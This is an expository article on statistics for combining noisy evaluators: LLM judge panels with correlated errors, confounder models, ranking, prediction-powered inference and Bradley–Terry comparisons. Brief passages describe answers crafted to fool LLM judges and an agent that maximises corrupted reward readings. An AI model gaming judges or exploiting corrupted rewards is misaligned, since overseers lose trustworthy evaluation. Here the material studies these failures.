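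In the first step, a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by (1 − FNR) / FPR, and a fail multiplies them by FNR / (1 − FPR). Suppose half the answers are correct and, of the three judges above, the best passes an answer and the other two fail it. The odds are 9 × 1/4 × 3/7, or 27 to 28, so the answer has a 49% chance of being correct. If the middle judge passes it instead and the other two fail it, the chance is only 16%. A simple majority vote would reject the answer in both cases.

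### How many judges are enough?

Having at least as many facts as unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) describes a case with four pass/fail judges and three hidden categories of answer. It has 15 facts and 14 unknowns, yet infinitely many solutions fit.

Allman and colleagues build on Joseph Kruskal's theorem about three-way tables, which gives a sufficient condition. With pass/fail verdicts and two categories, the batch must contain both correct and wrong answers, and each of the three judges must pass correct answers at a different rate from wrong ones, so that no J is zero. The error rates and the share of correct answers are then unique, except that nothing shows which category is "correct". This is the mirror image again, which they call label swapping. Kruskal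 also showed that two judges are never enough.

For more categories, Allman and colleagues proved that a number of pass/fail judges equal to

2 × ⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1

is enough for r categories, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is three judges for two categories, five for three or four, and seven for five to eight. If the judges themselves grade on a scale with r levels, three are enough. These last results are "generic", meaning that they can fail for some exact coincidences among the error rates, but such coincidences have probability zero if the rates are drawn at random from a continuous range.

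### When judges share mistakes

All of this assumes independent errors. Suppose the first two judges learned from the same material and now share some mistakes. Their accuracies are still 0.9 and 0.8, but both are wrong on 5% of answers instead of the 2% that independence would give. They now agree on 80% of answers, and their average product rises from 0.48 to 0.60. The calculation becomes

a₁² = 0.60 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.80, so a₁ ≈ 0.894,

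which credits the first judge with an accuracy of 0.947. The second judge goes up from 0.80 to about 0.835. The third judge, whose errors are independent, drops from 0.70 to about 0.68, because it disagrees with a pair that seems more reliable than it is.

Torrance (1994) found the same pattern when evaluating medical tests. Dependent observers looked more accurate than they were, and independent observers in the same group looked less accurate. The danger was greatest when the disease was rare and the false-positive rate was high, a combination common in screening.

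With only three judges, the equations usually have a plausible solution whether or not the judges' errors are independent, so the investigator can't tell from the solution whether they are. A fourth judge can reveal the dependence. If its errors are independent of the others' and its accuracy is 0.8, solving the equations for judges 1, 3 and 4 gives the first judge's true accuracy of 0.90, while solving them for judges 1, 2 and 3 gives 0.947. The mismatch shows that some judges share mistakes. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that correcting the estimate also requires knowing which tests (here, judges) depend on each other.

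If all the judges make the same mistake, there may be no mismatch to find. Suppose every judge assesses whether an answer is long, with some independent errors. The verdicts are then independent once length is fixed, and every trio gives consistent results. But the estimated accuracies measure how well the judges spot long answers. The calculation finds whatever hidden property makes the verdicts independent, and we can't tell from the verdicts whether that property is correctness.

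More judges don't necessarily help either. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that a rule that assumes judges err independently can keep making errors however many judges there are, even if it knows every judge's exact error rates and every judge is better than chance. Suppose 30% of judges pass any given wrong answer. For 70% of correct answers, 90% of judges pass the answer, but the other 30% have some feature that puts most judges off, and only 10% pass them. A single judge then passes 66% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, which is quite informative. But when only 10% of a huge panel passes an answer, the rule treats this as overwhelming evidence that the answer is wrong, although only correct answers get so few passes. If half the answers are correct, the rule misjudges 15% of all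 answers, and adding more judges doesn't fix this.

With enough judges, a rule based on the pattern would make almost no errors, since it could distinguish 10% from 30%. Correlated votes can therefore contain all the information needed, if the investigator knows how they are correlated. Balasubramanian and colleagues try to learn this from unlabelled votes. Their model adds a number for each pair of judges to measure how strongly their votes are correlated, and this number can differ between correct and wrong answers. With six language models as judges, it was 90% accurate at judging relevance, 79% at judging toxicity and 68% at judging summaries, compared with 82%, 72% and 61% for weighted voting that assumed independence.

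### Nine judges, two effective votes

Developers often use panels of language models from different companies in the hope that their mistakes will differ. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how much the mistakes differ across nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which newer models have since replaced. In the main test, each model read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority label of 100 human annotators. The test used 1,000 items from each of three datasets.

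Kohli measured how strongly each pair of judges erred on the same items, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means identical errors. On the dataset called MNLI, the average over all 36 pairs was 0.391. A formula from survey sampling turns this into a number of *effective votes*, the number of independent judges whose average would be as noisy as the panel's:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation).

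Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. At this correlation, even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

To measure how much the correlation hurts, Kohli simulated judges who had the same error rates but voted independently. The simulation used separate error rates for easy, medium and hard items, so that errors due only to an item's difficulty would not count as shared error.

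| Dataset | Effective votes | Accuracy if independent | Actual panel | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 94.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 91.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 96.3% | 88.7% | 91.2% |

On MNLI, the panel fell 22 percentage points short of the simulated panel and did no better than its best member, although identifying that member requires knowing the correct answers. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the more than 99.9% expected under independence.

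Choosing models from different companies barely helped. Pairs from the same family were only slightly more correlated than other pairs, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the effective number of votes to 1.94. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found higher correlations within a developer's models. It also found them among more accurate models, which suggests that the problem will persist as models improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors were also correlated with those of "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of automated judge. Language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and the correlation persisted when the researchers switched to each vendor's higher tier.

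Some of the judges' shared errors on MNLI may not be errors, because on 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the official answer. But ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation between the judges' errors, since the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

Kohli also tried other ways of combining the votes. The Dawid–Skene method scored 70.7% on MNLI, slightly worse than a majority vote, and did best on AlphaNLI, where it closed 10.5% of the gap to the independent panel. Weighting judges by their accuracy on labelled items gained 0.2 points on MNLI. No stable method closed more than 11% of the gap on any dataset. Weights based on the correlations were unstable. They closed 21% of the gap on a fourth dataset, where the judges chose the better of two answers, but lowered accuracy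 on AlphaNLI.

Kohli's experiment shows that the usual methods don't recover the lost accuracy from this panel. It doesn't establish Kohli's broader conclusion that no weighting scheme could extract a third independent opinion from about 2.2 effective votes. Effective votes measure how noisy an average is. In the example with the unpopular correct answers, the judges' votes are highly correlated, yet a rule that uses the pattern of votes makes almost no errors. A method that models why the judges err together might still recover the lost accuracy.

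### Modelling what the judges share

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a judge's score depends on the answer's true quality and on *confounders*, which are other properties, such as length or style, that sway several judges at once. It estimates both quality and confounders from the scores alone, then grades each answer by its estimated quality.

The method starts from a table of how each pair of judges' scores varies together after accounting for all the other judges' scores. It splits this table into two parts. One has only a few non-zero entries, for pairs of judges with a direct connection, such as two versions of the same model. The other contains broad patterns that a small number of hidden factors can explain. The next step depends on the kind of score.

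For numerical scores with a bell-shaped distribution, Zhao and colleagues prove that the factors are identifiable if they are independent of each other, differ in strength and have *orthogonal* links to the judges. Orthogonal means that if one multiplies each judge's link to quality by its link to the confounder, the products add up to zero. This demanding condition fails if every judge gives higher scores to better answers and also to longer ones, because all the products are then positive. The proof tolerates small violations, but a preference for long answers that all the judges share is not a small one. The error grows with the size of the violation and shrinks as the factors become easier to tell apart by strength.

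When quality and the confounder are each either present or absent, CARE does not need orthogonal links. It needs three groups of judges whose scores are independent once both quality and the confounder are fixed. Quality and the confounder together define four hidden categories, such as "good and long" or "bad and short". CARE recovers these from how the three groups' scores vary together, much as two categories can be recovered from the scores of three independent judges.

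Either way, the investigator has to decide which factor represents quality. By default, CARE picks the strongest one, assuming that quality affects all the judges while a confounder has a weaker effect or affects fewer of them. If length sways the judges more than quality does, CARE will grade answers by length. When this is likely, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings as a safeguard.

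CARE was tested on 12 datasets with panels of 11 to 20 small language models. It had the lowest average error on each of the six datasets with numerical scores. Its largest improvement, 26.8%, was over majority voting on the UltraFeedback dataset. Majority voting is a weak way to combine numbers, and the improvement over a plain average on that dataset was about 9%. Across all six datasets, CARE reduced the error by 17% relative to averaging and 13% relative to majority voting.

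On the six datasets with yes/no or preference verdicts, one of CARE's two versions was the most accurate method on five. The largest gain was on a summarization dataset, where CARE scored 81.4% and the best competing method scored 71.8%. However, the two versions often gave very different results, and an investigator without an answer key might not know which to trust. On a dataset of Reddit preferences, one version scored 69.5% and the other 54.3%, while a majority vote scored 62.6%.

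CARE also reduced errors on answers designed to fool judges, each consisting of a stock phrase or a punctuation mark. A majority vote passed 44% to 67% of the answers in each of the six types. CARE passed none in two types and 37% to 50% in the other four.

Kohli's argument that methods like CARE would face the same limit as the others is not strong. It rests on the finding that the correlations on the nine-judge panel don't follow model families, but CARE looks for factors that affect judges of any family. Kohli did not run CARE on the panel, and Zhao and colleagues did not measure how far their own panels fell short of panels of independent judges, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

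### Ranking systems without knowing their scores

Sometimes the investigator only needs to know which of several systems is right most often, which can be much easier than knowing which answers are correct. Suppose the earlier judge, which passed 50% of one system's answers, passes 60% of a second system's. If the judge is perfect, the systems are right 50% and 60% of the time. If it passes every correct answer but also a third of wrong ones, they are right 25% and 40% of the time. The second system is better in both cases.

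*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that with two score levels, such as pass and fail, one judge is enough to rank the systems correctly, given unlimited data and two assumptions. The judge must be more likely to pass a correct answer than a wrong one, and its error rates must be the same for every system. The expected verdict is then FPR + J × θ, which rises with θ because J is positive. Judges that are also among the systems being ranked may favour their own answers. The ranking is still identifiable with at least two judges and four systems, provided each judge has the same error rates for every system except itself.

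With three or more score levels, the ranking can depend on errors that nobody can see. Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 3 and gives two systems these scores.

| System | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Average if the judge is accurate | Average if the judge is harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 10% | 1.70 | 1.95 |
| B | 50% | 20% | 30% | 1.80 | 1.90 |

If the judge is always accurate, system B is better than system A. But if the judge is harsh and gives a 1 to a third of the answers that deserve a 2, then for every two 2s it gives, another answer deserved a 2 and got a 1. System A has more 2s, so it gets most of the benefit when we correct for this, and A is then better than B. Both explanations fit the scores perfectly, so more data can't show which is right.

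The geometry in the paper's title shows why two levels are different from three. With two levels, each system's scores are a point on a line between the judge's typical scores for wrong and correct answers. Moving the ends of the line changes the distances but not the order. With three levels, each system is a point inside a triangle whose corners are the judge's typical scores for answers of each true level. The corners are unknown and many triangles contain all the points, so tilting the triangle can change which system is closest to the top corner. If the systems are far apart, every possible triangle may give the same order, so the problem mainly affects closely matched systems.

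Vossler and colleagues prove that adding judges doesn't solve this in general. Their result is compatible with Kruskal's theorem, which allows three judges to identify any number of levels if they all use the same scale. Vossler and colleagues use only the overall distribution of scores that each judge gives each system, and they don't assume that the judges err independently, so they can't learn anything from how often judges agree on the same answer. An investigator who is confident in independence can use that agreement to find the corners of the triangle. Otherwise, other knowledge is needed, which Vossler and colleagues supply by stating in advance how probable different error rates are. They then check how much the ranking changes under other assumptions. In some tests, this approach raised the share of their uncertainty ranges that contained the true value by 30%.

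Even with two levels, the ranking can be wrong if the judge's error rates differ between systems. Suppose system A is right 60% of the time and system B 50%, and the judge passes every correct answer. If B's wrong answers are long and confident, the judge may pass 40% of them but only 10% of A's wrong answers. It then passes 70% of B's answers and 64% of A's, so it ranks B above A even though B is less accurate.

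## What can be recovered when a judge's errors do not average out?

If a judge is biased, more feedback from the same judge gives the learner a more precise estimate of the judge's opinion, which may differ from the truth. A learner that knows how large the bias can be can still recover the truth to within roughly that amount. If the bias could take any form, the learner can't infer anything about the reward from the feedback alone. In that case, trusted labels can correct the judge's average, as long as they don't contain the same mistakes.

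### The cost of a small bias

The guarantee for HELiX requires that no false hypothesis fits the feedback better than the true one on average. Xu and colleagues also consider a weaker condition, in which the average loss of the true hypothesis can exceed the lowest achievable loss by up to Δ on any action:

E[ℓ(a, O, η)] ≤ ℓmin(a) + Δ.

The regret bound then gains a term of order √Δ per round. If Δ is 0.01, √Δ is 0.1, so the added term is on the order of 100 after 1,000 rounds and 1,000 after 10,000.

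More data doesn't remove this term, because the true hypothesis's loss can now exceed another hypothesis's by Δ in every round. To keep the true hypothesis on the list, the learner has to add Δ × T to the tolerance after T rounds. The tolerance per round then shrinks toward Δ instead of zero, so false hypotheses that fit almost as well as the best one stay on the list forever. With a squared loss, every hypothesis whose predicted reward is within √Δ of the judge's average score stays on the list. The true reward and a false hypothesis's prediction may be at opposite ends of that range, so they can differ by as much as 2√Δ.

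Because of the square root, even small biases have a large effect, and halving the slope requires a judge with a quarter of the bias. Errors in working out what reward a hypothesis implies have a smaller effect. If such an error is at most δ, it increases the bound in each round by an amount proportional to δ rather than to its square root.

A judge can also be right on average over all actions and still be wrong about the best one. Suppose a writer has two stories.

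| Story | True reward | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost story | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Romance | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The average over both stories is 0.65 in each column, so the judge is neither too harsh nor too lenient overall. But a writer who trusts the scores will always send the romance and lose 0.1 each time. The true hypothesis has an excess squared loss of 0.1² on each story, so Δ is 0.01 and the regret per round is exactly √Δ. More scores would only make the writer more confident that the romance is better.

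If a judge's average score for every story is within 0.1 of its true reward, those averages rank two stories correctly whenever their true rewards differ by more than 0.2. In general, a limit on the bias guarantees the correct order only when the rewards differ by more than twice that limit.

### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens without such a limit. An agent moves between states, such as the rooms of a house, and reads its reward from a sensor. In each state, an unknown *corruption function* turns the true reward into the sensor's reading. In one example, a house robot's sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward.

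Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the agent can't exclude any reward function or corruption function. Then every possible world has a counterpart where a state worth r is worth 1 − r instead, and where a different corruption function makes the observed rewards identical. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, so if it earns G over t steps in one, it earns t − G in the other.

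Let M and m be the most and the least that any strategy could earn in the original world. The most that any strategy could earn in the mirror world is then t − m, so the agent's regrets in the two worlds are

M − G and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.

The agent's regrets in the original and mirror worlds add up to M − m whatever it does, so at least one of them is at least (M − m)/2. For example, suppose that in the original world the best strategy earns M = 90 over 100 steps and the worst earns m = 10. An agent that earns 90 there has no regret in that world but a regret of 80 in the mirror world. An agent that earns 50 has a regret of 40 in both.

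Everitt and colleagues agree that the theorem is unsurprising, because it allows every kind of corruption and so leaves no connection between readings and rewards. They also prove that limiting the number of corrupt states isn't enough to prevent large losses. In one of their constructions, at most two states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state in one step, and high rewards are common. An agent that maximises its readings can still end up in a corrupt state permanently. An agent that tries to estimate the true reward can do equally badly, because in some world with the same readings, the state it prefers has the lowest reward and another state has the highest. With ten states open to corruption, both agents can lose 0.9 per step in the long run.

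The agent learns about each state only while it is there, so nothing contradicts a false reading. *Decoupled* feedback lets the agent learn about a state from elsewhere, for example through stories or a supervisor's evaluations. Suppose at most one room distorts what the robot learns there. If the robot is told in three different rooms how valuable it is to stand in the shower, at least two of the reports are right, so a majority vote gives the true reward. In general, if up to q states are corrupt, the agent needs reports from more than 2q states, or a single report from a state it knows to be safe.

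This solution suits errors that depend on where the agent is. But if the supervisor is wrong about showers, the robot will get the same wrong evaluation of them whichever room it is in. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that mistaken evaluations probably call for different assumptions. They also suggest choosing at random among high-scoring states instead of always taking the top one. This doesn't recover the reward, but it limits the damage when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

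### Preferences and mistakes

A similar ambiguity arises when a learner infers a reward from a person's behaviour. An editor who rejects every ghost story may dislike ghost stories, or may love them and consistently act against that preference.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. The learner observes only the result, p(R). Let −p be the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then

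(−p)(−R) = p(R),

so the opposite reward explains the behaviour equally well. In fact every reward fits, because the planner could ignore the reward and produce the same behaviour regardless. The proof assumes that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

Choosing the simplest explanation that fits the behaviour probably won't identify the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any pair of planner and reward has to reproduce the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Some absurd explanations are almost that short, such as that the editor has no preferences, or that the editor never makes a mistake and wants exactly what they do. A reasonable explanation also has to separate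 preferences from biases, which takes extra information and probably a longer program. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds only a short instruction, so simplicity hardly favours a reward over its opposite.

The comparison depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could invent a language in which the reasonable explanation is the shortest, and they argue only that this won't happen in a reasonable language. Another objection is that their argument may also count against preferring simplicity in physics, where that preference seems to work well. Physicists explain observations by combining laws with starting conditions, and one could invent absurd combinations there too. A possible answer is that the universe may follow simple laws, whereas people may have no single reward that drives their behaviour, so the simplest account of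 what they do might not mention a reward at all.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or how they reason that can't be learned from observation alone. People seem to share some of these, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. For example, a learner could assume that editors do better by their own standards than they would by always choosing the opposite. This rules out the reversed reward, much as assuming that judges are better than chance rules out the mirror image in a panel's votes, but it still leaves open the possibility that the editor wants exactly what the editor does.

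### Ambiguous instructions

Feedback can also mislead when the judge makes no careless mistakes but interprets the task differently from the developer. *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to label comments as toxic or safe, with no mention of sarcasm. "That was a brilliant move, genius" is toxic if sarcastic attacks count, but safe if only literal insults do.

Anahtarci calls feedback *target-blind* if its distribution is the same whichever reading the developer intended. Suppose the two readings disagree on a share D of comments. A classifier can match at most one reading on each of those comments, so its error rates under the two readings add up to at least D, and at least one of them is D/2 or more. If 20% of comments are sarcastic, no learner can guarantee an error rate below 10%, however many target-blind labels it has. A learner that tosses a coin to choose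 a reading achieves 10% on average.

The floor can be higher when there are more than two possible labels. If k labels are defensible for a comment and the learner picks one at random, it is wrong with probability 1 − 1/k. Anahtarci proves that if any defensible label could be the intended one, the lowest error rate a learner can guarantee is the average of this probability over all comments. For comments with three defensible labels, that rate is 67%.

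To estimate the floor without correct answers, Anahtarci treats a label as defensible if a language model assigns it at least a set probability. In a test with a small, older model, Qwen 2.5-3B, one prompt produced a floor reliably above zero. A paraphrase of that prompt did not, and neither did prompts that stated an exact rule.

The proof of the floor is simple and convincing, but the estimate is harder to interpret. A model may split its probability between two labels because the comment is hard for it to label, even if the instruction is clear. The method also considers each comment separately, so the labels it counts as defensible may not all fit one coherent reading. In the Qwen test, the two complete readings that Anahtarci tried failed the check required for the result to apply to them. The estimated floor is therefore specific to a particular model and prompt, and human readers might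 find the same instruction clear.

The floor disappears if the learner can get feedback that depends on the intended reading. In the example, the developer could label a few sarcastic comments or add a sentence about sarcasm to the instruction.

### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a judge passes 62% of a large batch of answers, and trusted labels show that it passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. The Rogan–Gladen correction described earlier (subtract the false-positive rate, then divide by J) estimates the share of correct answers as

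(0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60.

This correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the batch as in the trusted sample. If the wrong answers in the batch are more persuasive than those in the sample and the judge passes 30% of them, its overall pass rate rises to 66%. The corrected figure is then also about 66%, although only 60% of the answers are correct.

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the judge's average bias directly:

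1. The judge grades the whole batch and passes 62%.
2. The developer draws 200 answers at random from the same population and obtains trusted labels for them.
3. On these 200 answers, the judge passes 125 and the trusted labels pass 121, so the judge is too lenient by 4/200, or 2 percentage points.
4. The developer subtracts 2 points from 62% and gets 60%.

PPI works even if the judge's errors depend on length, style or anything else, because the random sample includes such errors in the same proportions as the batch, apart from chance variation. But it corrects only the average and doesn't show which individual answers are correct.

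If the trusted sample isn't random, Rogan–Gladen can be the better choice. Suppose 50% of the trusted answers and 60% of the batch are correct, but the judge's error rates are the same in both. The judge is too lenient by 5 points on the trusted sample, so PPI gives 57%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 60%, because it assumes only that the error rates are the same.

### Which correction needs fewer labels?

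With a random sample, PPI needs fewer trusted labels. Developers can reduce the number further by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimate = trusted pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on the batch − judge's pass rate on the trusted sample).

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The numbers below are for the judge in the example. They come from the formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, assuming an unlimited supply of judge verdicts and a target standard error of 2 percentage points.

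| Method | Trusted labels needed |
|---|---|
| Trusted labels alone | 600 |
| Rogan–Gladen | about 602 |
| Ordinary PPI | about 349 |
| PPI with the best weight, 0.71 | about 301 |

Here Rogan–Gladen needs as many trusted labels as estimating the share of correct answers from trusted labels alone. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) explains that such methods typically estimate the judge's error rates first, then use them to correct its pass rate. They use the trusted labels only to estimate the error rates, so they discard the direct evidence those labels give about the share of correct answers.

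*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, in large samples, ordinary PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen for every imperfect judge that is better than chance. For pass/fail verdicts, no standard method is more precise than PPI with the best weight. For verdicts with more than two possible values, fitting a curve that relates the judge's scores to the truth can give even more precise estimates.

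With a poor judge, ordinary prediction-powered inference (PPI) can be less precise than using the trusted labels alone. Suppose half the answers are correct and the judge is right 60% of the time on both correct and wrong ones. Ordinary PPI then needs 60% more trusted labels to reach the same precision. Choosing the best weight for the judge's scores avoids this by relying on them less.

The same paper tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. It used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to judge three match-ups between Claude Opus 4 and other models, and treated 10% of the human votes as trusted labels. With Rogan–Gladen, the 90% confidence intervals were almost useless, averaging 76 to 96 percentage points wide. They averaged 35 to 44 points with ordinary PPI and 27 to 30 with the best weight. Without correction, the intervals never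 contained the true win rate in three of the six combinations of judge and match-up.

### The factor-of-two limit

In the example, the best correction halves the number of trusted labels needed. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can reduce the number further if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

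The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the truth. A judge can make each trusted label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, however many verdicts the judge provides. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² is at most 1/2 if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model's answers are. Each trusted label is then worth at most two.

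Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and the judge makes 100 mistakes grading the answers. Even if the judge catches all 100 wrong answers, it must fail 100 correct ones, so half of its 200 fails are false alarms. The developer can't learn the share of false alarms from the judge and has to estimate it from trusted labels. With the judge's grades, each trusted label is as informative as 1.8 trusted labels without them.

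The theorem applies when grading is pass/fail, trusted labels are drawn at random, and the method uses only the verdicts, without modelling how they depend on the question. The limit is higher if judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, Dorner and colleagues give a limit of 2/ε for PPI, so a judge with a tenth as many mistakes could make each label worth up to 20. In their tests with older models on two benchmarks, pass/fail verdicts more than doubled the value of each label only when strong models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. When Llama 3.1 405B was the judge and gave probabilities instead of verdicts, the value also slightly more than doubled for Llama 3 70B, but it less than doubled for models closer to the judge's level or better.

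How often a judge agrees with the truth is a poor guide to how many trusted labels it saves. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a judge passes 90% of its answers at random. The judge agrees with the truth 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and has the correct pass rate, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are correct, so they save no trusted labels.

Without correction, a judge can rank models that are more accurate than it in reverse order. Suppose a judge answers yes/no questions with 80% accuracy and marks other models by whether they give the same answers. One model has 85% accuracy and another has 95%, and both are right wherever the judge is right. The judge marks a model wrong whenever the model corrects one of the judge's errors, so the 85% model scores 95% and the 95% model scores 85%.

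### Trusted labels with the judge's mistakes

PPI corrects the judge toward the trusted labels, so it can't remove mistakes in those labels. Suppose again that 60% of answers are correct and the judge passes 62%. If the people who supply the trusted labels pass every correct answer but also 15% of wrong ones, they pass 66% on average. PPI then moves the estimate from 62% to 66%, further from the true 60%. More labels would only narrow the confidence interval around 66%.

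Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, shows how to measure this kind of contamination under strong assumptions. The method needs at least two judges and two *anchors*, which are sets of supposedly trusted scores for the same answers. It assumes that

judge's score = quality + shared error + own noise

anchor's score = quality + λ × shared error + own noise,

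where quality, the shared error and the noise terms are all independent. (This λ has nothing to do with the weight in PPI.) A clean anchor has a λ of 0, while a λ of 1 means that the anchor contains the shared error as strongly as the judges do.

Let Q be the variance of quality and S the variance of the shared error. The example in the last column uses Q = 1, S = 1, and anchors with λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.5.

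| Pair of scores | Covariance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges (K) | Q + S | 2.0 |
| Judge and anchor 1 (M₁) | Q + λ₁S | 1.2 |
| Judge and anchor 2 (M₂) | Q + λ₂S | 1.5 |
| Two anchors (P) | Q + λ₁λ₂S | 1.1 |

The investigator can calculate these four covariances from the scores and solve for the four unknowns, starting with

Q = (K × P − M₁ × M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂) = (2.2 − 1.8) / (3.1 − 2.7) = 1.

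The other rows then give S = 1, λ₁ = 0.2 and λ₂ = 0.5. Neither anchor has to be clean. A method that assumes one anchor is clean can give very inaccurate estimates. In one of Sunkavalli's simulations, the shared error had a correlation of 0.6 with the errors of the anchor assumed to be clean and 0.5 with those of the other anchor. That method estimated the 0.5 correlation as almost exactly zero, while Sunkavalli's formula gave 0.50.

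The formula fails when an anchor's λ is 1, because the anchor then acts as another judge and the denominator is zero. When λ is close to 1, the estimates become unstable. The formula also can't distinguish quality from an error that affects every judge and anchor equally, so it counts that error as quality.

Errors that only the judges share can make a contaminated anchor look clean. If the judges share these errors because they come from the same model family, comparing judges from different families removes the bias. If the errors come from a prompt that the whole panel uses, no comparison within the panel can reveal them, and Sunkavalli advises against using the formula.

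Whether the contamination is identifiable also depends on the type of score. Many judges give marks on a short scale, such as 1 to 5, which shows the order of the answers but not the distances between them. If all the judges and anchors use such scales, no number of anchors makes the contamination identifiable, and correlations of 0.3 and 0.8 can fit the same data. With at least three anchors on a continuous scale, it becomes identifiable again, although the estimates are much noisier.

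No real panel has yet met the formula's assumptions. Sunkavalli tested three human raters on 431 stories and six language models on 499 answers, and both panels failed a preliminary check that every pair of judges has the same covariance. For the language models, Sunkavalli also built three artificial anchors with correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7, applied the formula despite the failed check, and got 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03. The last value is impossible because a correlation can't be greater than 1.

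## Can a reward be recovered from noisy comparisons?

A learner can recover a reward from noisy comparisons, up to an additive constant, if it knows how the judge's errors depend on the rewards. People usually find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to give consistent scores. Chatbot developers use these choices in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which infers a reward from them and trains the chatbot to produce answers with high reward.

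### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual assumption is that judges make fewer mistakes when one answer is much better than the other. In the *Bradley–Terry model*, also called the Boltzmann model, the probability that a judge prefers answer a to answer b is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(a) − r(b)))),

where r is the reward and β measures how consistent the judge is. A judge with a β of 0 picks at random, and one with a very large β almost never picks the worse answer. With β = 1, a reward gap of 1 gives a preference rate of 73.1% and a gap of 2 gives 88.1%.

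A learner who knows β can run the formula backwards:

r(a) − r(b) = ln(P / (1 − P)) / β.

If an editor with β = 1 prefers one story to another in 73.1% of comparisons, the difference in reward between the stories is ln(0.731 / 0.269), or about 1. An editor who never erred would pick the better story every time, whether the difference was 0.01 or 100, so the writer would learn only the order. Skalse and colleagues prove that error-free comparisons leave more of the reward unknown than comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise do.

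The size of the gaps between rewards matters when an action has an uncertain outcome. Suppose the writer can send a safe story worth 0 or an experimental one with an even chance of being worth −1 or w. The experiment is worthwhile only if w is above 1. An error-free editor ranks the three outcomes the same way at w = 0.9 and w = 1.1, so the ranking doesn't determine which story is better to send. But an editor with β = 1 prefers the successful experiment to the safe story 71.1% of the time at w = 0.9 and 75.0% at w = 1.1. An error-free editor could also show which is better by comparing the safe story directly with the gamble. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a larger version of this example.

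The calculation depends on the exact shape of the noise. In the Thurstone–Mosteller model, where the judge's errors follow a normal distribution, a preference rate of 99% implies a gap 3.8 times as large as a rate of 73.1% does. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap is 4.6 times as large.

### What the comparisons leave open

Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the gaps between rewards, so it doesn't change the preference rates. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that identification also depends on which items the judge compares. If an editor compares ghost stories only with ghost stories and romances only with romances, the writer can't tell how the best ghost story would do against the best romance. A chain of comparisons has to connect all the items.

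If the judge's consistency is unknown, the scale is unknown too, because doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward.

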